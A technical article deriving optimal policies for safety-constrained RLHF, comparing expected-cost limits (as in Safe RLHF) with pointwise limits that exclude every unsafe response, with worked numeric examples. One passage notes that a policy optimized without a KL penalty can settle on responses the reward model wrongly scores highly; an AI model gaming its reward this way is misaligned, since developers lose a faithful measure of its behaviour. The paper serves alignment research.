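# Expected-Cost and Pointwise Safety Constraints in KL-Regularized Language Model Alignment

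## The alignment objective and two ways to add a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to adapt a language model to what people want. Developers train a separate model to score responses roughly as human judges would, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The basic method optimizes a single score. If that score measures helpfulness, a thorough answer to a dangerous question can score highly, so some researchers score harm separately and limit it.

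A safety constraint can limit either the average harm or the harm of each response. An expected-cost constraint caps the average harm score across prompts and responses, while a pointwise constraint requires every response the model can produce to be safe. Safe RLHF, a method from a group at Peking University, first formulated the problem with a pointwise constraint but trained with an expected-cost constraint. The two constraints have different optimal policies, and a model that satisfies the expected-cost constraint can still give a user a harmful response.

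### The objective

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the model's full reply. A policy π(y|x) gives the probability of each response to each prompt. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so we can treat the response mathematically as a single choice from a very large finite set. The reference policy π_ref is the model's response distribution before alignment. Developers have usually already fine-tuned this model on example conversations.

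The reward model r(x,y) scores how helpful response y is to prompt x. Developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use the Bradley–Terry model, fitting r so that σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)) matches the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₀. Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A cost model c(x,y), fitted in the same way to separate judgments, scores harm. A positive cost means the response is unsafe, and a cost of zero or less means it is safe.

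With no safety constraint, alignment solves this problem:

maximize over π:  E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The first term is the average reward, over prompts from the training distribution and responses from the policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the policy puts any probability on a response that the reference policy never gives, so the optimal policy can only reweight responses that the reference policy could already produce.

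The second term penalizes drift from the reference policy because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a policy that maximizes reward without this penalty can end up on a narrow set of responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) instead puts 1/β in front of the KL term, so its large β corresponds to a small one in the formula above. Training code usually estimates the divergence from samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common method, in which each token carries a penalty of β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two policies, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

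### The reward tilt

This problem has an exact solution. The policy can choose a separate distribution for each prompt, so it is enough to fix one prompt and solve for that. The best policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),  where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β, then divided by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. Any distribution of this form is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, and the one with only the reward in the exponent is the reward tilt.

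The proof takes a few lines, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* has a compact version. Put both terms of the objective under one sum:

Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The definition of the tilt rearranges to r(x,y) = β log Z(x) + β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Substitute that for r, and the π_ref terms cancel. What remains is

objective = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π_r. So the reward tilt is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is β log Z(x).

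The identity also shows that any policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π_r). A policy that must satisfy a constraint therefore does best by making KL(π ‖ π_r), its divergence from the reward tilt, as small as the constraint allows.

Two properties of the reward tilt matter for safety. First, the ratio of the factors it applies to two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the policy. Second, the exponential of a finite number is never zero, so a low reward makes a response rarer but can't rule out a response that the reference policy can give.

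*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update in which π_ref is the prior over responses, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many RLHF-style algorithms, including those in the style of PPO (proximal policy optimization, which Safe RLHF uses), optimize surrogates that approximate the KL-regularized objective. Training therefore only approximates the tilted distribution, and a given trained model may differ substantially from it.

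### Four responses to one prompt

Take a single prompt, set β = 1, and suppose that only four responses are possible.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | Cost c | π_ref × exp(r) | Reward tilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, a refusal | 0.20 | 0 | −2 | 0.200 | 0.045 |
| B, a safe answer | 0.50 | 1 | −1 | 1.359 | 0.308 |
| C, a mildly harmful answer | 0.25 | 2 | +1 | 1.847 | 0.419 |
| D, a severely harmful answer | 0.05 | 3 | +4 | 1.004 | 0.228 |

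The fifth column sums to Z ≈ 4.41, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the last column.

Alignment makes this model more helpful but also much more dangerous. Mean reward rises from 1.15 under the reference policy to 1.83 under the tilted policy, but mean cost also rises, from −0.45 to 0.93. The share of unsafe responses (C and D together) increases from 30% to 65%, and the probability of the severely harmful response increases from 5% to more than 20%.

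The KL term does restrain the policy. Always answering D would earn the top reward of 3, but it would incur a divergence of log 20 ≈ 3.00, for a net value of about zero. The tilt achieves log Z ≈ 1.48, and the unchanged reference policy achieves 1.15. The restraint weakens as β falls. At β = 10 the tilt gives D only 6% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 it gives D more than 99.9%. The restraint does not depend on how harmful a response is, because the costs do not enter the calculation, and the tilt would be the same if D had a cost of 400.

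The example assumes that the more harmful answers are also the more helpful ones, which is a difficult case but does occur. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) illustrates it with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other gives well-organized instructions, and it is the better response if judged only on helpfulness.

### A Lagrange multiplier as a price

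The standard tool for adding a limit to an optimization problem is the Lagrange multiplier. It replaces the limit with a penalty for each unit of the limited quantity. The size of the penalty is adjusted until the solution to the penalized problem stays within the limit.

The reward tilt already involves a multiplier. *EXACT* (2026) derives the tilt by attaching one to the requirement that probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, adding a little probability to any response must change the objective by the same amount, because otherwise moving some from one response to another would improve it. With β = 1, this means r − log(π/π_ref) must be equal for all four responses, and it is. For example, it is 0 − log(0.0453/0.20) ≈ 1.48 for the refusal and 3 − log(0.228/0.05) ≈ 1.48 for the severely harmful answer. This common value is log Z, and it equals the multiplier up to a constant and a sign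 convention.

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty per unit of cost, where cost measures harm. The policy then maximizes r − λc, minus the KL penalty. If λ is too low, the average cost exceeds the limit and λ must increase. If the policy would stay within the limit without the constraint, λ is zero and the constraint changes nothing. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness" and note that λ = 0 recovers the reward tilt.

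A cap on an average needs one multiplier, while separate caps on each item need one multiplier per item. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) draw this contrast explicitly in *Every Sample Counts*, but their "pointwise" requirement is weaker than the one defined above. They constrain the model's behavior on each example in a training distribution, such as the probability that it refuses each unsafe prompt. This leaves open what else the policy might say to the same prompt.

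### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues begin with the strict version. Their equation 9 reads, in the notation used so far:

maximize E[r(x,y)]  subject to  c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy can produce

They describe this as their primary goal but then give it up. The constraint would require guaranteeing safety for all potential responses to a prompt, which they write "is not straightforward using RL methods."

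They do not elaborate, but one difficulty is that reinforcement learning improves an average estimated from sampled responses. An unsafe response with a probability of one in a million will almost never turn up in the sample, so training gets no signal about it, yet one such response is enough to violate equation 9. A more basic obstacle is that a language model's output layer gives every token some positive probability, so every unsafe string has some chance of appearing unless something outside the model blocks it.

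Their replacement, in equations 10 and 11, is

maximize E[r(x,y)]  subject to  E[c(x,y)] + d ≤ 0

The average runs over prompts as well as responses. The constraint requires the mean cost to be at most −d, where d is a new hyperparameter, so the budget is τ = −d and a larger d is stricter. Dai and colleagues used d = 0 in their first round of training and d = 3 in the second and third. Because the constraint limits an average, they could use a single multiplier λ and update it alongside the model's weights (their equation 12).

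Dai and colleagues reasonably call the new problem a surrogate. They also say that d serves to control the probability of harmful responses, but d directly controls mean cost. In the four-response example, the reference policy has a mean cost of −0.45, so it satisfies the replacement constraint at d = 0 even though 30% of its responses are unsafe. The same policy fails under equation 9.

None of these equations contains the KL term. Dai and colleagues add it during training, as a per-token penalty. Chittepu and colleagues write the complete problem in one place:

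maximize E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)  subject to  E[c(x,y)] ≤ τ

This is the expected-cost problem in its usual form, and it has become the default. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to a bound on expected harmfulness as the "standard constrained RLHF objective" and credits it to Dai and colleagues, without mentioning that they had first written down something stricter. (Readers who look up the equations should know that the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), numbers them differently. The pointwise constraint is equation 7 there, and the expected one is equations 8 and 9.)

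### Where the cost model puts zero

Both constraints compare a cost with a fixed number, so the zero of the cost scale needs a definite meaning. Pairwise comparisons cannot provide one, because they only show which of two responses is more harmful, and adding 10 to every cost leaves every comparison unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless because it does not change the tilted policy, but adding one to the cost would make the condition "c ≤ 0" arbitrary.

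Safe RLHF fixes the zero with a second kind of label. Crowdworkers first mark each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" means that it poses no risk in any of 14 harm categories, from hate speech to financial crime. Only then do they rank pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The cost model trains on the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks together, by minimizing

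−log σ( c(x,y_w) − c(x,y_l) ) − log σ( s_w c(x,y_w) ) − log σ( s_l c(x,y_l) )

averaged over the data. Here y_w is the more harmful response of the pair, y_l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which gets the order right. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

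Dai and colleagues justify the extra terms with an imaginary response y₀ that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has cost zero. Marking a response unsafe then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than y₀, and the Bradley–Terry probability of that ranking is σ(c(x,y) − 0) = σ(c(x,y)). The cost therefore gives a rough idea of how likely a response is to be marked unsafe. A cost of +4 (response D) corresponds to a probability of about 98%, and a cost of +1 (response C) to about 73%. The example treats both responses as unsafe because the pointwise constraint depends only on the sign of the cost.

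The cost model learns to tell safe responses from unsafe ones mainly from the safety marks. In an ablation, Dai and colleagues trained a model on the harmlessness rankings alone. It predicted 69.5% of held-out preferences correctly but only 55.4% of the safety marks, not much better than chance, and they found no threshold that separated safe from unsafe responses. The first-round cost model, trained with the extra terms, predicted 95.6% of the marks and 74.5% of the preferences correctly.

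An expected-cost constraint doesn't need a meaningful zero if it measures improvement over the reference policy. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the aligned model's average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by a chosen margin, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the difference between them. The pointwise constraint has no equivalent, because it needs a zero to define the safe set.

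## The expected-cost constraint and its exponentially tilted optimum

The expected-cost problem adds a limit on expected cost to KL-regularized reward maximization, whose exact solution is the reference policy exponentially tilted by the reward r. The constrained optimum is also an exponential tilt of the reference policy, with r − λc in the exponent instead of r. An exponential tilt never reduces a positive probability to zero, so the optimal policy can still produce any unsafe response that the reference policy can, even though it meets the cost budget.

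### Folding the cost into the score

Write J(π) for the alignment objective and C(π) for the mean cost, both averaged over prompts:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),  C(π) = E[c(x,y)]

The problem is to maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ. The Lagrangian adds the unspent part of the budget to the objective, at a price of λ per unit:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ (τ − C(π)),  with λ ≥ 0

A policy below the budget earns a bonus, and a policy above it pays a penalty. Reward and cost are averages over the same responses, so they merge into a single average:

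L(π, λ) = E[r(x,y) − λc(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λτ

The last term does not depend on the policy. For a fixed λ, what remains is the original alignment problem with r − λc as the score. The derivation of the reward tilt works for any score, so the maximizer is

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β ) / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to prompt x. The formula also factors as the reward tilt multiplied by exp(−λc/β) and renormalized. The constraint therefore tilts the reward tilt a second time, away from costly responses.

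The normalizer Z_λ(x) varies by prompt, but all prompts share the same λ. This shared λ is the only link between prompts, so once it is known, each prompt can be solved separately. The mean cost on a particular prompt can exceed τ.

With several constraints, each gets its own multiplier. Huang and colleagues treat this general case, using separate scores for properties such as harmlessness and fairness. Their scores measure safety rather than harm, so they add the weighted scores to the reward instead of subtracting them.

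### The dual function

The policy π_λ is optimal for the penalized problem at any λ, but an arbitrary λ does not solve the constrained problem. If λ is too small, the policy breaks the budget. If it is too large, the policy gives up more of the objective than the budget requires. The dual function identifies the right value. It is the largest value that the Lagrangian can take at a given λ, and it has a closed form:

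g(λ) = β E[ log Z_λ(x) ] + λτ

The expectation is over prompts. Z_λ(x) is an average of exp((r − λc)/β) over responses from the unaligned reference policy, so developers can estimate g from that policy's samples before they train anything. Huang and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues both build their methods on this.

The identity that proved the reward tilt optimal also applies to the new score. For any policy π,

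L(π, λ) = g(λ) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

where the divergence is again an average over prompts. If π meets the budget, then λ(τ − C(π)) is at least zero, and J(π) is at most L(π, λ). So

J(π) ≤ g(λ) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ) ≤ g(λ)

Every value of g is therefore a ceiling on what a policy within the budget can achieve, and the lowest ceiling is the most informative. The slope of g is

g′(λ) = τ − C(π_λ)

which is the budget minus the mean cost of the tilted policy. At a minimum with λ above zero, the slope is zero, so π_λ spends the budget exactly. The bonus term in the Lagrangian then vanishes, and J(π_λ) equals g(λ). The policy reaches the ceiling, so no other policy within the budget can beat it. Any rival falls short by at least β KL(π ‖ π_λ), which makes the optimal policy unique.

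This equality between the best achievable objective and the minimum of g is called strong duality. It reduces a search over all distributions on text to a search over one number, λ. That search is easy because g is convex. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β, so it is never negative.

The multiplier is unique unless that variance is zero. Huang and colleagues show that, with one constraint, the variance is zero only when the score depends on the prompt alone. All responses to a given prompt are then equally harmful, so no policy can change the mean cost. With several constraints, the corresponding problem is redundancy, where some weighted combination of the scores depends only on the prompt.

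### Strict feasibility

The argument so far relies on the assumption that g has a minimum at some finite λ. Strict feasibility guarantees this. It requires that some policy π̃ have a mean cost strictly below τ. Huang and colleagues list strict feasibility as their first assumption, and Chittepu and colleagues also assume it, calling it a Slater condition.

To see why this is enough, put π̃ into the Lagrangian. Since g(λ) is the maximum over all policies,

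g(λ) ≥ J(π̃) + λ (τ − C(π̃))

The right-hand side is a straight line with positive slope, so g eventually rises and, because it is convex, has a minimum at a finite λ ≥ 0. This minimum is at most g(0), so the same line implies that the optimal λ is at most (g(0) − J(π̃)) / (τ − C(π̃)).

In the four-response example with τ = 0, the reference policy can serve as π̃. Its mean cost is −0.45 and its objective is 1.15, while g(0) is log 4.41 ≈ 1.484. The optimal multiplier therefore can't exceed about 0.74. In general, the reference policy is strictly feasible whenever its mean cost is below the budget. When Huang and colleagues require a positive margin of improvement over the reference policy, it is not strictly feasible, so another policy is needed to show strict feasibility.

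In the same example, the refusal has the lowest cost, −2. If τ = −2, no policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, and the only policy that meets it always refuses. That policy's objective is log 0.2 ≈ −1.61. The dual function g decreases toward this value as λ grows but never reaches it. Strong duality still holds in the sense that the optimal values are equal, but no finite multiplier produces the optimal policy. If τ < −2, no policy meets the budget and g decreases without bound.

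Near that edge the multiplier exists but can be very large. Chittepu and colleagues search for λ only within a bounded interval, partly because the minimizer might otherwise not be finite. In one of their experiments λ reached about 17 at a budget of −4.5, and a budget of −5 was infeasible.

Strong duality applies to policies that can be any distribution over responses. These distributions form a convex set, since a weighted average of two distributions is also a distribution, and its expected cost is the same weighted average of their expected costs. The distributions that a neural network can represent may not form a convex set. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the resulting gap between the best value over all distributions and the dual value over model weights. It proves that alternating updates to the model and λ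 can find an optimal constrained policy up to this parametrization gap.

### When the budget is slack

If the reward tilt already meets the budget, it is the solution. The slope of g at λ = 0 is τ minus the mean cost of the reward tilt. In this case the slope is nonnegative, so the minimum of g over λ ≥ 0 is at zero.

The constraint binds when the budget is below the mean cost of the reward tilt, which is the optimal policy without the constraint. In the four-response example, that mean cost is 0.93. A budget of 1 would therefore be slack, and the model would still give unsafe responses 65% of the time. A budget of 0 binds, even though the reference policy satisfies it comfortably.

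The two cases combine into one condition, λ(τ − C(π_λ)) = 0, known as complementary slackness. Either the multiplier λ is zero or the policy's expected cost equals the budget τ. A developer who sets a budget should therefore not expect the optimal policy to be any safer than the budget requires, unless the extra safety doesn't reduce reward.

### The example with a budget of zero

With β = 1 and τ = 0, the multiplier must make the mean cost of the tilted policy zero. Multiplying each weight from the reward tilt by exp(−λc) turns this condition into

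−2(0.200)e^(2λ) − 1.359e^λ + 1.847e^(−λ) + 4(1.004)e^(−4λ) = 0

The solution is λ ≈ 0.302.

| Response | Cost c | π_ref | Reward tilt | r − λc | Optimum for τ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, a refusal | −2 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.60 | 0.094 |
| B, a safe answer | −1 | 0.50 | 0.308 | 1.30 | 0.475 |
| C, a mildly harmful answer | +1 | 0.25 | 0.419 | 1.70 | 0.353 |
| D, a severely harmful answer | +4 | 0.05 | 0.228 | 1.79 | 0.078 |

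The policy meets the budget even though it gives an unsafe response 43% of the time. The two safe responses contribute −0.664 to the mean cost and the two unsafe ones contribute +0.664, so the mean is zero.

The constrained optimum is safer than the reward tilt but less safe than the reference policy. The probability of the severely harmful answer is 8%, compared with 23% under the reward tilt and 5% under the reference policy. The unsafe share is 43%, compared with 65% and 30%. The constraint allows the optimum to be less safe than the reference policy because the reference policy's expected cost was below the budget, and the optimum raises expected cost to the budget to increase reward.

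In the r − λc column, the severely harmful answer still has the highest score of the four. Its cost of 4 lowers that score by only about 1.2 points, leaving it just ahead of the mildly harmful answer. Its probability therefore grows by the largest factor relative to the reference policy, about 1.55. It stays fairly rare only because the reference policy rarely produced it.

Strong duality also holds numerically. The mean reward is 1.41 and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.06, so the objective is about 1.35. The dual function at λ = 0.302 is the log of the new normalizer, log 3.87, which is also about 1.35. Meeting the budget lowers the objective by about 0.13 from its unconstrained value of 1.48.

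### Every possible response remains possible

The 43% depends on the numbers in the example, but C and D would keep some probability with other numbers too. Like the reward tilt, π_λ gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, as long as the response's reward and cost are finite, λ is finite, and β is above zero.

A bound on the scores gives a bound on how much the policy can suppress a response. Suppose, as Chittepu and colleagues do, that rewards and costs are bounded, say by R and K in absolute value. The exponential factor for any response is then at least exp(−(R + λK)/β), and the normalizer is at most exp((R + λK)/β). Hence

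π_λ(y|x) ≥ π_ref(y|x) exp( −2(R + λK)/β )

Assuming bounded scores seems reasonable in practice. Huang and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model's scores appeared to be bounded for a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to 1,000 prompts.

The result follows from the mean-cost limit and the KL term, not from a quirk of the Lagrangian method. A policy whose mean cost is strictly below the budget can give a harmful response a sufficiently small positive probability and stay within the budget. The KL term favors doing so, because as a response's probability approaches zero, the gain in the objective per unit of added probability grows without limit and eventually exceeds any finite cost penalty.

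Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, present a theorem that covers the exceptions. They look for the distribution closest to a pretrained language model that meets prescribed averages, such as half of all generated texts mentioning a female character. The solution is an exponential tilt of the model, multiplied by an indicator that removes texts with zero probability under every distribution satisfying the constraints. With a requirement on averages, the tilt's multipliers are typically finite and the indicator removes nothing. In the four-response example with τ = −2, the budget allows only the refusal, so the indicator would remove the other three responses.

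We can infer little about how often a response appears from its positive probability alone, since most possible strings will never appear. Users care about the total probability of unsafe responses, and the expected-cost constraint has no term for it.

### A statistical reading: batches that happen to meet the budget

The tilted optimum π_λ also arises from conditioning on average cost. Suppose we draw n responses to one prompt independently from the reward tilt and keep the batch only if its average cost is at most τ. As n grows, the distribution of a response picked from a kept batch approaches π_λ, with the same λ that solves the constrained problem.

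This is a case of the conditional limit theorem, or Gibbs conditioning principle. It comes from statistical mechanics, where physicists wanted the distribution of one particle's energy given the total energy of a large system. *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) gives a proof for simple cases that also shows why an exponential appears. Multiplying the probability of each response by exp(−λc/β) and renormalizing changes the probability of a whole batch by a factor that depends only on the batch's total cost. Batches with the same total cost therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the tilt has no effect once the total is known.

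We choose λ so that the tilted policy has a mean cost of exactly τ. A batch with average cost τ is rare under the reward tilt but typical under the tilted policy. Conditioning on a typical event changes almost nothing about the distribution of a single response, so in the limit the response follows the tilted policy. Conditioning on an average cost of at most τ gives the same limit, because nearly all batches that meet this budget have an average cost close to τ.

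A second explanation connects the theorem to the optimization problem. The probability that a large batch has roughly the proportions of some distribution π is about exp(−n KL(π ‖ π_r)), a result known as Sanov's theorem. Every distribution π within the budget also satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_r) ≥ KL(π ‖ π_λ) + KL(π_λ ‖ π_r)

*The concentration game* (2026) explains that batches whose proportions differ from the closest distribution by a divergence of δ are therefore less likely by a factor of about exp(−nδ), so they become negligible as n grows. The closest distribution within the budget is the constrained optimum, by the same identity that proved the reward tilt optimal. In the example, that divergence is 0.13, equal to the loss in the objective.

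*Gibbs conditioning extended, Boltzmann conditioning introduced* states a finite version of the theorem, which requires a finite number of possible outcomes and a closed convex set of allowed distributions that does not contain the source distribution. A limit on mean cost defines a closed convex set. The source here is the reward tilt, which lies outside that set exactly when the budget binds. If the reward tilt has a mean cost below τ, nearly every large batch meets the limit and the conditioning has no effect, which is the slack case with λ = 0.

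For more general outcomes, *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) adds the regularity condition that the smallest divergence from the source must be the same whether or not the set's boundary is included. When costs are bounded, a budget that can be met with slack satisfies this condition. The draws must also be independent. The result applies to one response, or a fixed number of responses, as n goes to infinity. It does not extend to the whole batch, whose responses depend on one another through their total cost.

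Csiszár extended the 1981 result from limits on averages to general convex constraints in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984), according to *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008). The 2008 paper adds a bound on how quickly the number of inspected draws may grow with n.

Conditioning on an inequality for the average cost is safer than conditioning on an exact value. Van Campenhout and Cover give the example of a variable that can equal 0, 5 or the number π = 3.14159…. If the average of n draws is exactly π, every draw must have been π, whatever the original probabilities. Learned costs are real numbers with no common spacing, so conditioning on an average of exactly τ could fail in the same way.

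This interpretation is exact for a single prompt. With many prompts, it requires holding the mix of prompts fixed and conditioning only on the responses, because alignment takes the prompt distribution as given. If the prompts in the batch were also random, keeping only the low-cost batches would change the mix of prompts too, making those that tend to draw harmless responses more common.

Direct calculation in the four-response example confirms that small batches behave differently from large ones. In a batch of three, the severely harmful answer can survive only if the other two responses are both refusals, and it makes up just 0.2% of the responses in surviving batches. In very large batches, many other responses can help offset its cost, and its share approaches 8%. In a batch of one, the average cost is that response's cost, so the condition rejects every unsafe response, exactly as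 the pointwise constraint does.

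## The pointwise constraint and its truncated optimum

The pointwise constraint requires unsafe responses to have zero probability on every prompt. Its optimal policy is the truncated tilt, which removes the unsafe responses from the reward tilt and rescales the probabilities of the safe ones to sum to one. This policy never produces a response with positive cost. It can lose much more of the alignment objective than a policy that only has to keep mean cost at zero, and it loses the most on prompts where the reward tilt rarely produces a safe response.

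### Zero probability on every prompt

Write S(x) for the safe set of prompt x, the responses with c(x,y) ≤ 0. The constraint is

Σ_{y not in S(x)} π(y|x) = 0  for every prompt x

Probabilities are never negative, so the sum is zero only if each unsafe response has probability zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the constraint as requiring the cost of "every possible response" to stay below zero. Training changes a response's probability but not its cost, so "possible" must mean having nonzero probability under the policy. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method built on the pointwise constraint, explicitly requires unsafe responses to have zero probability.

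Sampling can't establish that a policy meets this constraint. If a model gives n safe responses in a row, a standard 95% confidence bound shows only that its probability of an unsafe response is below about 3/n. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) reports a safety rate of 100% for its decoding method on a model that already had safety training, and 91.04% on one that did not. The test set has 3,400 samples, so with one response to each, a perfect score would still be compatible with an unsafe response about once in 1,100. The paper also counts a response as safe if its accumulated cost stays within a budget of 10, which is looser than a threshold of zero.

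Ji and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is stronger than this measurement. They require each response to stay within its cost budget "almost surely", which they explain as "with a probability approaching one". In probability theory, almost surely means with probability exactly one. When the set of responses is finite, this requires every response with positive probability to stay within budget, as in the pointwise constraint. A probability approaching one describes a sequence of policies, each of which may still give unsafe responses. Their proof supports the stricter meaning because it assigns an infinite cost to any violation, so a policy with a finite expected cost must have zero probability of violating the budget. Their implementation replaces the infinite cost with a large number.

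### Deriving the truncated tilt

Any policy π falls short of the unconstrained optimum by β KL(π ‖ π_r), where π_r is the reward tilt. The best policy under the pointwise constraint is therefore the one closest to the reward tilt among those that give only safe responses. Let q(x) be the probability that the reward tilt gives a safe response to prompt x:

q(x) = Σ_{y in S(x)} π_r(y|x)

The truncated tilt is the reward tilt conditioned on the response being safe:

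π_S(y|x) = π_r(y|x) / q(x)  if c(x,y) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

A policy that meets the constraint puts all its probability on the safe set, where π_r equals q(x) π_S. Substituting this into the divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π_r) = KL(π ‖ π_S) − log q(x)

and the objective on the prompt becomes

β log Z(x) + β log q(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_S)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π_S. The truncated tilt is therefore the unique optimum. The derivation needs no multiplier because the constraint applies to each prompt separately, with no shared budget to divide among them.

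Removing unsafe responses from the reference policy and then tilting by reward gives the same policy as tilting first and then removing them. In the four-response example, the reference policy gives the refusal (A) 0.20 and the safe answer (B) 0.50. Removing the two unsafe responses and renormalizing raises these to 0.286 and 0.714. Tilting by exp(r) and renormalizing again gives 0.128 and 0.872, the same values as tilting first.

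| Response | Cost c | Reward tilt | Expected-cost optimum, τ = 0 | Truncated tilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, a refusal | −2 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.128 |
| B, a safe answer | −1 | 0.308 | 0.475 | 0.872 |
| C, a mildly harmful answer | +1 | 0.419 | 0.353 | 0 |
| D, a severely harmful answer | +4 | 0.228 | 0.078 | 0 |

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* calls the pointwise problem hard to solve with neural networks. The derivation shows that the optimum has a simple formula, so the difficulty is in getting a network to match it.

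### Odds among safe responses

Truncation divides the probability of every safe response by the same number, q(x), so their relative odds don't change. The safe answer is about 6.8 times as likely as the refusal under both the reward tilt and the truncated tilt. Under the expected-cost optimum it is only about 5 times as likely, because the refusal has the lower cost and the cost penalty favors it even though both responses are safe. The truncated tilt depends on each cost only through which side of zero it falls on, so it would be the same if the refusal had a cost of −200 or if the mildly harmful answer had a cost of 0.01.

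Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use the same construction in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* to train models that write mathematical proofs. A verifier marks each attempt as correct or incorrect, and the target distribution is the base model with the incorrect attempts filtered out. They want to preserve the relative odds of the correct attempts because some theorems may have only unusual proofs, and training for a high success rate tends to make those even rarer.

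They also prove that a finite reward for correctness is enough in the limit. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every incorrect answer gets 0, the tilted policy converges to the filtered one as β goes to zero. This result does not extend to problems with a separate helpfulness reward, because lowering β also magnifies differences in helpfulness. If we subtract 1 from the reward of each unsafe response in the example, the severely harmful answer still has the highest score of the four, at 2, so its probability approaches 1 as β goes to zero.

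### A reward of minus infinity

Kim and colleagues derive the truncated tilt by changing the reward. They define

r_c(x,y) = r(x,y)  if c(x,y) ≤ 0, and −∞ otherwise

and solve the ordinary alignment problem with r_c in place of r. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the reward-tilt formula removes every unsafe response and rescales the rest.

Changing the reward this way is equivalent to imposing the constraint. A policy with any chance of an unsafe response has a mean reward of minus infinity, so it ranks below any policy that meets the constraint and has a finite objective. For each policy that meets the constraint, r_c and r give the same mean reward, so the ranking of those policies doesn't change.

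A finite penalty can only approach this result. Kim and colleagues also analyze the version that subtracts a fixed penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response. Suppose all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the reference policy gives a safe response with probability at least δ on every prompt. They show that the optimal policy's unsafe probability is at most ε if

C ≥ r_max − r_min + β log((1−δ)/δ) + β log((1−ε)/ε)

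In the example, rewards run from 0 to 3 and δ is 0.7. The formula gives a penalty of about 9.1 to reduce the unsafe probability to 0.1%. By direct calculation, 7.5 is enough; the formula's value is higher because it covers the worst arrangement of rewards. For small ε, each further tenfold reduction in the unsafe probability adds about 2.3β to the required penalty, so no finite penalty can reduce that probability to zero.

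The finite-penalty policy has the same relative probabilities among safe responses as the truncated tilt, because the penalty does not change their rewards. The two policies differ only in that the finite-penalty policy gives some probability to unsafe responses.

### The price of exclusion

The objective at the truncated tilt is β log Z(x) + β log q(x), compared with β log Z(x) at the reward tilt. The price of the constraint on a prompt is therefore

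−β log q(x)

In the example, q is 0.353 and the objective falls by 1.04, from 1.48 to 0.44. A drop in mean reward from 1.83 to 0.87 accounts for 0.96 of this, and a larger divergence from the reference policy accounts for the remaining 0.08. The expected-cost constraint with a budget of zero lowers the objective by only 0.13.

The truncated tilt also has a lower mean reward than the reference policy, whose mean is 1.15. Alignment under this constraint appears to make the model less helpful because the reward model gives full reward to helpful answers to dangerous questions, which the truncated tilt never produces.

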